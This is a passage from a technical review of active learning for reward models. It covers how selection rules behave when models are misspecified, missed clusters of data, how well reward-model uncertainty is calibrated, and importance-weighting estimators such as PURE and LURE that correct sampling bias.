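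Tang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the target error. It includes the worst-case misspecification error multiplied by the largest ratio of a query's frequency in the target to its frequency among the chosen queries. In the example, that ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, for ordinary prompts. The limit builds on *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* by Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024). They note that a correct regression model still converges on the truth when the inputs shift in well-behaved ways, but that researchers understand much less about shifts combined with a wrong model.

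### A selection rule for wrong models

Based on this analysis, Tang and colleagues propose a rule called R-IDeA, which scores each candidate query by multiplying three factors:

$$A(q)=\mathrm{EIG}(q)\times\Big(1-\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(h\cup\{q\},\,p)}{\mathrm{MMD}(h,\,p)}\Big)\times\sigma\Big(\frac{|\hat f(q)-g(q)|-\tau}{\kappa}\Big)$$

EIG is expected information gain. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two sets of queries are, so the middle factor favours a query that brings the existing set $h$ closer to the target. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much this matters. In the last factor, $g$ is a second model that the researchers train to fit the same answers while differing from $\hat f$ by at least $\tau$. It stands in for the unknown $\bar f$. The factor is large where the two models disagree, so in practice it works much like disagreement in an ensemble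 of two. ($\kappa$ only controls how sharp the threshold is.)

The theoretical case for the last factor has a gap. Theorem 2 of the paper states that a query is de-amplifying if the distance between $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ is large enough. But de-amplification depends on the signs of the two errors, which can't be determined from that distance. The paper is also inconsistent about the signs. Its decomposition counts errors with opposite signs as de-amplifying, but its selection rule targets queries where the errors have the same sign, reasoning that new data there would correct an error that adds to the model's own.

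The rule still did well in three simulated problems with wrong models, none of which involved preferences.

| Problem | What the model got wrong | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Fitted a line to a quadratic | 10 | R-IDeA had the lowest error |
| Locating two sound sources | Background level and strength of the sources | 30 | R-IDeA had the lowest error, with the least representative queries |
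| Timing blood samples after a drug dose | Assumed two absorption pathways instead of one | 10 | R-IDeA had the lowest error, with the least representative queries |

The last two results suggest that representativeness isn't the only thing that matters when a model is wrong, but they don't show that de-amplification explains the gain. In the regression problem, the model is a straight line, so the (de-)amplification term is zero over the target, and the rule must have succeeded by reducing estimation bias.

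The results also depended on the settings, and in each of the three problems some choice of $\lambda$ and $\tau$ made R-IDeA worse than random sampling. This happened at $\lambda=1$ for locating sounds, and at $\lambda=0.25$ for blood samples and for the regression with a cubic true curve, so no value of $\lambda$ is obviously safe. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work. Until then, a developer would need labelled cases from the target to tell whether R-IDeA was helping.

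### Assumptions that are likely to be false

A reward model usually assumes that one reward describes everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two groups each follow a Bradley-Terry model with different rewards, their combined choices generally don't follow any Bradley-Terry model. The paper illustrates this with two equally common types of user.

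| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. With unlimited data, DPO ranks it above response 1 if response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common. At 4%, DPO ranks response 1 higher. This happens because DPO ranks responses by how often they beat the sampled alternatives. Responses 1 and 2 are almost tied, but response 1 beats response 3 in 57% of comparisons and response 2 does so in only 52%. Sampling response 3 more often therefore favours response 1. Shirali and colleagues found similar sensitivity to sampling with a Pew survey question about buying electric cars, which 5,101 people answered. When they moved a fifth of the sampling probability among the four possible answers, a different answer ranked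 first.

Standard reward models also assume constant noise, so that a given difference in reward always produces the same choice probability. This seems unlikely when some comparisons take seconds and others require careful reading. Suppose people value detail equally on all prompts but answer less consistently on contested ones, choosing the more detailed response 70% of the time on ordinary prompts and 55% on contested ones. A model with constant noise learns a rate of 67% from random queries and 58% from actively selected ones. The selection rule over-samples the noisy answers, and the model fits their inconsistency as a weaker preference for detail. The amount of noise can also change a ranking. In the example with two types of user, with all three responses equally common, DPO ranks response 1 above response 2, but adding enough noise to halve the effect of every reward difference reverses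 the order.

Transitivity is a third assumption. If people usually prefer A to B and B to C, a reward model must predict that they usually prefer A to C. Psychologists have long debated whether individuals obey this rule, but groups can break it even if every member obeys it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people whose rankings are equivalent to ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a selection rule picks only the pairs A–B and B–C, the Bradley-Terry model fits both perfectly but predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

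Evidence from real comparisons also counts against the Bradley-Terry model. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study in which the model poorly fitted matches among about 200 chess programs. It also cites criticism of the model as a description of human preferences.

A larger reward model can learn from the text of a prompt that people want less detail on contested topics, which removes the error in the example with a single rate. But it still can't represent a cycle, or two people's opposite tastes unless its input identifies who is judging. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best Bradley-Terry reward fails to match people's preferences, some other way of sampling the same responses would produce a different reward. They propose a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. This model can represent cycles,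 and its best fit depends far less on how often each pair appears. But it doesn't give each response a score for a policy to maximise, so they train towards a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

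## Unqueried regions and false confidence

A more flexible model fixes the errors of a wrong model only where it has labels to learn from. If the model is confident but wrong about some kind of query, rules that select for uncertainty will not pick queries of that kind, so the model gets no labels to correct the error.

### A group that selection overlooks

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) illustrates this with cases that lie along a line, each with a true label of yes or no. The model is a threshold that predicts no for cases to its left and yes for cases to its right. The table uses the paper's group sizes and errors, but the positions are made up.

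| Group | Position | Share of cases | True label | Error with threshold at 50 | Error with threshold at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 | 45% | No | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 to 17 | 5% | Yes | 5% | 0 |
| C | 35 to 65 | 5% | No below 50, yes above | 0 | 2.5% |
| D | 90 to 100 | 45% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner starts with ten random labels, which will miss group B 60% of the time. Suppose they all come from A and D, with the highest no at 10 and the lowest yes at 90. The learner puts the threshold halfway between, at 50, and asks about the closest unlabelled case, at 51. The answer is yes, so the threshold moves to 30.5, halfway between 10 and 51. The closest unlabelled case is now at 35, on the edge of C, and the answer is no. From then on, the threshold always lies between a no and a yes inside C, so every later query also comes from C.

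The threshold approaches 50, which has an error of 5%. The best threshold lies between A and B and has half that error. More labels don't help until C runs out of cases, which never happens if the supply is unlimited. Random sampling would eventually find the best threshold, because one label in 20 would come from B.

The problem depends on the layout. If B lay between 28 and 33, the second query would have landed in it. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in high-dimensional data, where there are more places a group could be missed.

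Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, attributes the failure to judging confidence by a single best threshold. Every threshold between 10 and 90 fits the initial labels perfectly, but these thresholds classify B differently. A method can avoid this failure by keeping every threshold whose error is close to the lowest so far and asking about any case that they classify differently.

But keeping many candidates doesn't help if the method discards them too quickly. Suppose a Bayesian learner has a uniform prior over thresholds from 10 to 90 and assumes that labels contain no noise. It initially gives a case at 15 a 6% chance of being a yes. The most informative query is in C, and a single no there rules out every threshold further left, including the best one. The probability for the case at 15 drops to zero, although every case in B is a yes. The posterior then narrows around 50.

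### A mistake that all ensemble members share

The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose 75% of prompts in the target are routine, and for these, people prefer the more detailed response 90% of the time. Another 20% are contested. The last 5% come from people who need help urgently, and for these prompts, people prefer the detailed response only 20% of the time. If the initial random labels include no urgent prompts, every member of an ensemble learns that people usually prefer detail and predicts 0.90 for the urgent prompts too.

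Utility balance skips the urgent prompts because the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer the detailed response, 0.90, is far from 0.50. Ensemble disagreement and expected information gain skip them because the ensemble members agree. All three rules select contested prompts instead. The reward model therefore keeps scoring the detailed response higher on urgent prompts, although 80% of people prefer the shorter one, and a policy trained on it will write long answers to people in a hurry.

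Agreement among the ensemble's members is weak evidence because they have much in common. In one design that *RewardUQ* tests, 20 small reward heads share a single frozen language model. The heads start from different random weights, and a penalty keeps each one near its starting point to preserve the differences. But if the language model represents urgent and routine prompts the same way, no head can treat them differently.

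A narrow posterior has the same weakness. Suppose a model has one parameter, the effect of detail on the log-odds, and learns it from 1,000 routine comparisons. Each comparison contributes $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ units of information, so the posterior standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{90} = 0.105$. The 95% interval for the preference rate runs from 88% to 92%. The model also applies this interval to urgent prompts, where the true rate is 20%. More routine labels would narrow the interval without moving it toward 20%.

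Some methods can recognise unfamiliar text. *RewardUQ* also tests a Bayesian linear head, which computes its uncertainty about a response's reward as

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_i (z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\lambda I$$

Here $z$ is the language model's numerical representation of the prompt and response, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. The uncertainty is high if $z$ points in a direction along which the labelled pairs hardly differed. Urgent prompts would have high uncertainty if their representations differed from the others in such a direction. The full formula for $H$ also weights each pair by $p(1-p)$, but *RewardUQ* omits the weights to save computation. Without them, swapping the winner and loser of every pair leaves $H$ unchanged. The stated uncertainty then depends on which pairs people judged but not on their answers, so even a long run of surprising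 answers would not increase it.

Held-out queries chosen by the same rule would not reveal a missed group. In the threshold example, almost all of them would come from C, which the final threshold labels correctly, so their plain average error would be about zero instead of 5%. A random test set of 59 cases would have a 95% chance of including at least one from B.

### Missed clusters in text classification

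Text classification researchers call this the missed cluster effect. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) report in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning.

Each of 43 categories had its own classifier, which started from five relevant and five irrelevant documents. After 200 rounds of picking the most uncertain documents, the classifier for a category called GVIO found only 54% of the relevant documents, whereas one trained on all the labels found 77%. Yet 83% of the documents that the actively trained classifier marked as relevant were relevant, so a user who checked only those documents would think it worked well. Some categories were much worse, including one where 87% of the marked documents were relevant but the classifier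 found only 5% of all relevant documents.

To find the missing GVIO documents, the researchers searched the pool for words that were unusually common in the labelled set. The matching documents were about 15 times as likely to be relevant as documents in the pool overall, and the classifier had rejected most of the relevant matches.

*On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) describes a learner that overlooked an entire class. The researchers combined news and biomedical sentences into one dataset and trained the learner to find the names of people and cancers. Cancer names were far more common, and no sentence contained both kinds. In one run, the learner started from 20 sentences that contained neither. It focused on cancer names and missed people's names until it had labels for almost 30,000 words and punctuation marks. When it could select single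 words instead of whole sentences, it still needed over 4,000 labels before this changed. Throughout this period, it was confident and wrong about people's names. If the researchers had stopped earlier, they would have had a model that found cancer names fairly well but had not learned to recognise people's names at all.

Tomanek and colleagues designed this dataset to provoke the effect, so it is weak evidence of how often missed classes occur in practice. They also used two real datasets, in which about 26% and 31% of the sentences that mentioned the more common class also mentioned the rarer one. A learner that selects whole sentences from these datasets picks up the rarer class by accident. Preference queries may offer some of the same protection. For example, a contested prompt might also be urgent, so a query chosen for the disagreement would also provide some information about urgency.

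Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, consider a developer who will deploy a classifier only if it meets some minimum quality. The bias in actively selected data makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a class. They give evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the bias and identify the learned classes, although active learning can still succeed in some situations. *DEUCE* (2025) reports that the problem remains open for systems that start with no labels, because many proposed remedies need some labelled data first.

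### Budgets spent on unlearnable queries

Selection can also fail in the opposite way, by repeatedly choosing queries the model can't learn from. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than random sampling and sometimes did worse.

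To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the data and tracked the probability it gave to each question's correct answer. For 25% to 30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout training. The researchers looked at 100 of these questions from each of two datasets, and all of them belonged to recognisable types. Some required reading text in the picture or knowing outside facts. Others were too vague, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

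The active methods picked many of these questions early on and turned to easier ones only as they ran low. Rules based on total uncertainty picked them because the model was never sure of the answer. Even BALD, the expected information gain rule, picked them, because random variations of the model disagreed about the answers. More data can't resolve that disagreement if the model can't learn the answer.

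When the researchers removed the least learnable half of the pool, active selection needed a half to a third as many labels as random sampling. The benefit was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This supports their explanation, but removing these questions isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers needed all the labels to decide which ones to remove. Which questions are unlearnable also depends on the model. Today's models can read text in pictures, so many of these questions would no longer be outliers.

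A reward model faces similar queries when people's choices depend on something it can't work out from the text, such as whether an obscure claim is true. A numerical example from Dasgupta and Hsu carries over easily. Suppose the pool has two equally large groups of prompts. In the first, people split 50/50 and nothing in the text predicts their choices. In the second, the model errs 5% of the time but could learn to make no errors. A rule that samples each group in proportion to its error will take ten times as many queries from the first group. Out of 1,100 labels, only 100 will go to the second group, where the model could improve, compared with 550 under random sampling. Dasgupta and Hsu add that this can happen only when even the best achievable error is high, so the resulting model can't be much worse than the best one.

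### Tests of reward-model uncertainty

These failures matter less if a reward model's stated uncertainty is reliable across the whole target. Researchers usually check this by measuring calibration, which means that of all the predictions made with 80% probability, about 80% should come true. The standard measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates:

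$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\hat P(B_m)-\bar p(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number, $\bar p(B_m)$ is the average predicted probability and $\hat P(B_m)$ is how often the predicted outcome occurred.

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: the ensemble of small heads, the Bayesian linear head, an ensemble of lightly modified language models, and a DPO-trained model with random parts switched off. It trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Calibration error was typically below 0.10. A second measure, counting only how far observed rates fall outside the model's stated bounds, was typically below 0.04. No method was always best. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the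 choice of method, and starting from a model already trained to predict rewards helped. Larger models were more overconfident, which offset some of their gains in accuracy.

These results don't show how well calibrated a reward model is after active selection, because *RewardUQ* trained every model on a full dataset. RewardBench is also a fixed collection of comparisons, weighted by category, not a random sample of the prompts a deployed model would receive.

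Zhou and Biyik tested calibration after active selection in simulated robot control. Their method first trains a small neural network on eight labelled comparisons and records how its parameters change. From these changes it derives 200 directions in which the parameters can vary, and tracks a posterior over those directions alone. After each new answer, it updates the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The method can then choose queries by expected information gain without training an ensemble.

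After 60 further queries, this method had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. It came second to an actively trained ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. These scores come from one task with three random seeds. Zhou and Biyik used held-out comparisons, which the selection rule had not picked for training. They drew the pool at random from recorded robot movements, but they don't say whether they drew the test comparisons the same way. They also always listed the preferred movement second, so the second movement is preferred 100% of the time at every predicted probability. This makes their calibration figures hard to compare with those of *RewardUQ*, which counts each test pair in both orders.

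Active selection gave the new method only a small advantage over random queries, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), although the ensemble clearly benefited. With preference labels from real people, active selection did not improve any of the five methods. Zhou and Biyik suggest this is because the labels came from many people with different preferences. They also warn that working with only 200 directions could lead the model to neglect minority preferences. The posterior contains no uncertainty about parameter changes outside those directions, so it can be narrow even if the model needs such a change to be accurate.

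Even a good calibration score on randomly drawn comparisons can hide a missed group. In the example with urgent prompts, suppose the reward model's predictions are perfect on all other prompts. On the urgent ones, it predicts 90% when the true rate is 20%, an error of 70 points. These prompts make up only 5% of the target, so the expected calibration error is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. That is below the 0.05 limit *RewardUQ* set for reasonable calibration when choosing its training settings. A random test set of 3,000 comparisons would contain about 150 urgent prompts, enough to make the mistake obvious, but only to a developer who suspected that urgency mattered and checked those prompts separately.

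## Correcting the bias with importance weights

A developer can check urgent prompts separately only after suspecting that urgency matters. Importance weights can correct the bias even if the developer doesn't know which groups the selection rule neglected. They give more weight to answers whose queries the rule under-sampled relative to the target, and less to answers whose queries it over-sampled. This requires that the rule made some random choices, that every query had some chance of selection, and that the software recorded the probabilities.

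### Target share over selection share

Let $p(q)$ be a query's share of the target and $s(q)$ its share of the chosen queries. The weight is

$$v(q) = \frac{p(q)}{s(q)}$$

Multiplying each loss by its weight cancels the selection rule:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim s}\big[v(q)\,\ell(q)\big] = \sum_q s(q)\,\frac{p(q)}{s(q)}\,\ell(q) = \sum_q p(q)\,\ell(q) = r$$

In the example with ordinary and contested prompts, an ordinary prompt gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a contested one gets 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

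| | Ordinary | Contested | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Weight of each answer | 4 | 1/4 | |
| Total weight | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Error of the always-detail model | 30% | 55% | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 35% |
| Rate of preferring detail | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.65 |

The weighted averages recover both target values, whereas the plain averages were 50% and 0.50. A single-rate model fitted to the weighted answers would again give detail a reward advantage of 0.62 instead of zero.

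The cost is precision, because 20 ordinary answers now have to represent 80% of the target. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{20\times 4^2 + 80\times (1/4)^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{325} \approx 31$$

The weighted error estimate has a standard error of 8.3 points, compared with 4.8 for 100 random answers. That is still better than a 15-point bias. With fewer than about 20 answers in the same proportions, however, the plain average would have a smaller expected squared error.

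Weighting is wasteful when the model is correct. If people preferred detail 65% of the time on both kinds of prompt, the single-rate model would be right, and an unweighted fit would have the precision of 100 answers, while a weighted fit would have the precision of only 31. A Bayesian analyst who trusts the likelihood therefore has no reason to use weights. Weights make no difference to the model with a separate rate for each kind of prompt, because all the answers that inform a given rate have the same weight.

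### Queries that the rule never picks

The formula divides by $s(q)$, so every query in the target needs a positive selection probability. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that the weighted error of a fixed model is unbiased under any rule that meets this condition. The probabilities may depend on earlier answers. Given everything recorded so far, each new weighted answer still has the right expected value, so noise in earlier answers doesn't bias the average.

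This guarantee applies to the measured loss of a fixed model, but the parameters that minimise a weighted loss can still be biased in small samples. Weights couldn't have corrected the bias in Hauser and Toubia's conjoint data, because software that always asks about the closest pair has zero probability of choosing any other pair.

If a rule ignores a set of queries $I$ in a pool of $N$, Farquhar and colleagues show that their weighted estimates have the expected value

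$$r - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n\in I} L_n\Big]$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on query $n$. This is the value the estimates would have if the model made no errors on the ignored queries. In the example with urgent prompts, which make up 5% of the target, the reward model disagrees with 80% of people on them. If the rule never picks an urgent prompt, the estimate is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 points too low, however many other labels the developer collects.

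Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to give every query a chance of being picked. The software can turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes a query's probability grow exponentially with its score. Or it can pick a query at random some of the time and pick the top-scoring query the rest of the time.

The second option satisfies the condition but can leave the active choices with almost no influence. Suppose the software picks at random from a pool of 1,000 queries 10% of the time and otherwise takes the top-scoring one. A query that doesn't have the top score has a probability of 0.0001, a tenth of what it would have under random sampling, so its weight is about 10. The top-scoring query has a probability of about 0.9 and a weight of about 0.001. Out of 100 answers, the ten or so random picks carry nearly all the weight, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one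 based on ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they based probabilities on scores. Very sharp softmax settings made the estimates noisier, while probabilities proportional to the scores were too close to random sampling to show any benefit or harm from active selection.

### Weighting a stream of queries

The correction is simplest when unlabelled cases arrive one at a time. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, describe an algorithm for this setting. When case $x_t$ arrives, the algorithm computes a probability $p_t$ from the case and the record so far, then flips a coin that comes up "ask" with that probability. If it asks, it stores the answer with a weight of $1/p_t$. It then picks the model $h$ with the lowest weighted loss,

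$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell\big(h(x_t), y_t\big)$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 if the algorithm asked and 0 otherwise. A case with a one-in-five chance of selection thus counts five times when the coin favours it, and not at all the other four times.

If $p_t$ never falls below some minimum $p_{\min}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured loss of every candidate model is within

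$$\frac{\sqrt2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of its true loss, where $|H|$ is the number of candidates. The algorithm therefore converges on the best candidate even if all of them are wrong. The guarantee is loose, however. With 1,000 candidates, a minimum probability of 0.1 and 100,000 cases, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the measured losses are within 0.15 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

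Their main rule for setting $p_t$ keeps every candidate whose weighted loss is close to the lowest so far, then sets $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss that any answer could produce between two of them. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example with cases along a line, the thresholds at 11 and 50 classify group B differently, so the algorithm would request a label for every case from B that arrived while both thresholds were still candidates.

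If all the remaining candidates agree on a case, $p_t$ is zero. This doesn't affect the choice between candidates, because the missing answer would have changed all their losses equally. But it does bias the winner's measured loss, so a developer who uses this rule needs other data to report the model's error.

In tests on handwritten 3s and 5s, the algorithm performed about as well as a learner trained on all the labels, while using fewer than a third of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues also tried a simpler version on five standard datasets, using ten decision trees as the candidates and a minimum probability of 0.1.

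| Dataset | Error with active labels | Error with all labels | Share of labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.1% | 14.5% | 40% |
| Letter | 13.8% | 13.0% | 75% |
| Pima | 23.3% | 26.4% | 68% |
| Spambase | 9.0% | 8.9% | 44% |
| Yeast | 28.8% | 28.6% | 82% |

The table doesn't show how well an equally small random sample would have done. Noisy labels also limit how many labels any active method can save. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that in the worst case, active learning reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most about $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the lowest achievable error. That is a factor of 20 if the best model errs 5% of the time, but only four if it errs 25% of the time. People often disagree about which response is better, so the factor for preference data is at the low end of this range.

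The algorithm still attracts theoretical work, and *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives new error guarantees for it.

### Drawing from a pool without replacement

Preference queries usually come from a pool, and a query leaves the pool once someone has answered it. Plain importance weighting then gives a biased estimate of the mean loss. Suppose a pool has two queries with losses $L_a$ and $L_b$, and the software selects both for labeling in random order. The plain weight is $1/(N q_m)$, where $N$ is the pool's original size and $q_m$ is the probability of the $m$-th pick. The first pick has a probability of 1/2, so its weight is 1. The second is certain, so its weight is 1/2. The weighted average is therefore $\tfrac12(L_a + \tfrac12 L_b)$ or $\tfrac12(L_b + \tfrac12 L_a)$, depending on the order. The average of these two results is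 75% of the true mean loss, even though both queries have been labeled.

This happens because the second pick can represent only what is left in the pool. Farquhar and colleagues' plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE) adds back the losses of the queries already removed:

$$\tilde R_{\text{PURE}} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\frac{L_{i_m}}{N q_m} + \frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}L_{i_t}\Big)$$

Here $i_m$ is the $m$-th query picked and $M$ is the number of labels. Each term in the outer sum is an unbiased estimate of the target risk. But if the software picks query $a$ first, PURE gives $\tfrac34 L_a + \tfrac14 L_b$, so the earlier answer counts three times as much for no good reason. The levelled version (LURE) removes this imbalance:

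$$\tilde R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\Big(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\Big)$$

The product $(N-m+1)\,q_m$ is the pick's probability divided by its probability under random sampling from the remaining pool. If the two probabilities are equal for every pick, all the weights are 1 and LURE is the same as the plain average. The same is true once the developer has labelled the whole pool. If the labels are a small part of the pool, the fraction in front of the bracket is close to 1. In the example with ordinary and contested prompts, a pool of 10,000 and 100 answers would give weights within about 3% of 4 and 1/4.

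LURE usually varies less than PURE, and with a good selection rule it can also vary less than the plain average. In the ideal case, the rule picks each query with probability proportional to its loss. A single answer then gives the exact average over the pool, because $L/(Nq)$ is the same for every query. No real rule can do this, since it would need to know the losses in advance, but the ideal case shows why weights work best when the rule favours queries with high loss.

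Both estimators reweight the labeled examples to represent the pool, so they remove all the sampling bias only if the pool matches the target. If the pool were 60% ordinary prompts and 40% contested ones, LURE would estimate the error on that mixture. To reach the 80/20 target, the developer would also have to multiply the weights by 0.8/0.6 for ordinary prompts and 0.2/0.4 for contested ones.

### When weights help training

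Farquhar and colleagues first tested the weights by fitting a straight line to a curve. Their pool had 101 points, including a few in an isolated cluster, and the selection rule favoured points far from those already chosen. The unusual points had too much influence on the line when it was fitted without weights. Weighting brought it close to the line they would have fitted with every label and improved its predictions on new cases.

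Farquhar and colleagues then trained neural networks with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. To make the task harder, they gave 10% of the images random labels and included 100 times as many zeros as nines. They selected images using a softmax version of expected information gain. When used to measure the loss of a fixed network, the weights removed the bias without adding noise. But networks trained on the weighted loss did slightly worse on test images than networks trained on the unweighted loss. The results were similar with pictures of clothing and with a balanced set of digits. With a different kind of Bayesian network, the weights made little difference.

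They attribute this to sampling bias and overfitting partly cancelling each other out. In the digit experiment the two were similar in size, so removing the sampling bias left nothing to offset the overfitting. In the straight-line experiment, overfitting was tiny and cancelled little of the sampling bias.

This explanation is incomplete because training depends on how the loss changes as the parameters change, not on its overall level. Adding a constant to the loss would make the reported figure wrong but leave the trained model the same. Two errors could therefore cancel in the measured loss without improving the parameters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the selection bias acts as regularisation, which discourages overfitting, but their experiments don't show how it would do so.

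*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation with networks that overfit less. These networks average the predictions of their shallower and deeper layers, with a prior that favors the shallower ones. If cancellation explained the earlier result, importance weights should help these networks. But the weights had almost no effect on test performance across nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each.

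Murray and colleagues argue that the two biases can't cancel, because overfitting is a form of variance, and variance adds to squared bias in the expected squared error. They suggest instead that the weights reduced the bias but added about as much variance. This fits their results, though they didn't measure the two effects separately. Their test is also less decisive because the paper is inconsistent about which bias was larger. In one passage they report that overfitting was larger on the datasets shown, in which case Farquhar and colleagues would also have expected little improvement.

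A simpler reason may be that flexible models need weights less, because the mixture of queries affects them less. Farquhar and colleagues also cite work by Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton that questions the value of importance weights in deep learning. Farquhar's team informally surveyed 15 highly cited papers on active learning with neural networks and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

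In reward learning, Ackermann and colleagues use importance weights to correct for the policy's drift away from the labelled responses. With $\pi^1$ for the initial policy and $\pi^i$ for the current one, the weight for a pair is

$$v(x,y,y') = \frac{\pi^i(y\mid x)\,\pi^i(y'\mid x)}{\pi^1(y\mid x)\,\pi^1(y'\mid x)}$$

The developer has both policies, so it can compute these probabilities without new labels. But the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words, so small differences between the policies compound. If the current policy makes each token of a 200-token response 2% more likely, the ratio for that response is $1.02^{200} \approx 52$. For a pair of such responses, the ratio is about 2,750, so a few pairs could dominate the loss.

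The weights depend on how the data were selected, not on the model being trained, so they also give an unbiased loss for a different model. However, *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that they add variance.

### Measuring with chosen labels

Weights are safer for evaluation than for training because the finished model is not fitted to the test labels, so overfitting can't interfere. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for this purpose. The developer can also choose a selection rule that suits measurement, which may be quite different from one that suits training.

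Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine weighted labels with a model's predictions. Suppose a developer has $n$ cases and wants the average answer, such as the share of people who prefer the more detailed response. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(X_i) + \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\Big)$$

where $f(X_i)$ is the prediction for case $i$, $Y_i$ is the person's answer, $\pi(X_i)$ is the probability of asking for it, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the developer asks and 0 otherwise. The sum starts from the predictions and uses the labelled cases to correct them. For example, if the model predicts a rate of 0.60 for a prompt where the true rate is 0.45, and the developer labels it with probability 0.1, its expected contribution is 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.60)/0.1 = 0.45. The prediction can be wrong without biasing the result.

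The best rule asks about each case in proportion to the size of the prediction error to expect there:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(X) \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2 \mid X\big]}$$

In the example with ordinary and contested prompts, a model that predicted the true rates of 0.70 and 0.45 would have typical errors of 0.46 and 0.50. The ideal sample would then be 21% contested, barely more than the 20% in the target, so a rule that makes 80% of the queries contested is a poor way to measure the average.

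Zrnic and Candès prove that their confidence intervals are valid for large samples, even if the model and the rule change as labels come in, as long as both eventually settle. On data from opinion research, the census and protein science, the method could save over 80% of the labels that standard sampling needed for the same accuracy. The savings may be much smaller for preference data. In the example, even a model with exactly the right values for both rates would save only about 4% of the labels, because most of the variation comes from people disagreeing about the same kind of prompt. A model that could predict individual choices from the text would save more.

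The method is also sensitive to false confidence. For yes-or-no answers, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as $2\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability. If a reward model wrongly predicts 0.90 for urgent prompts, their uncertainty is 0.2, so the software samples them a fifth as often as prompts with a prediction of 0.50 and gives each answer five times the weight. If the model predicted 0.999, the ratio would be 500, and a single surprising answer could greatly change the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. Zrnic and Candès reduce this problem by mixing in some random sampling, which makes up half of the rule by default when labels arrive one by one.

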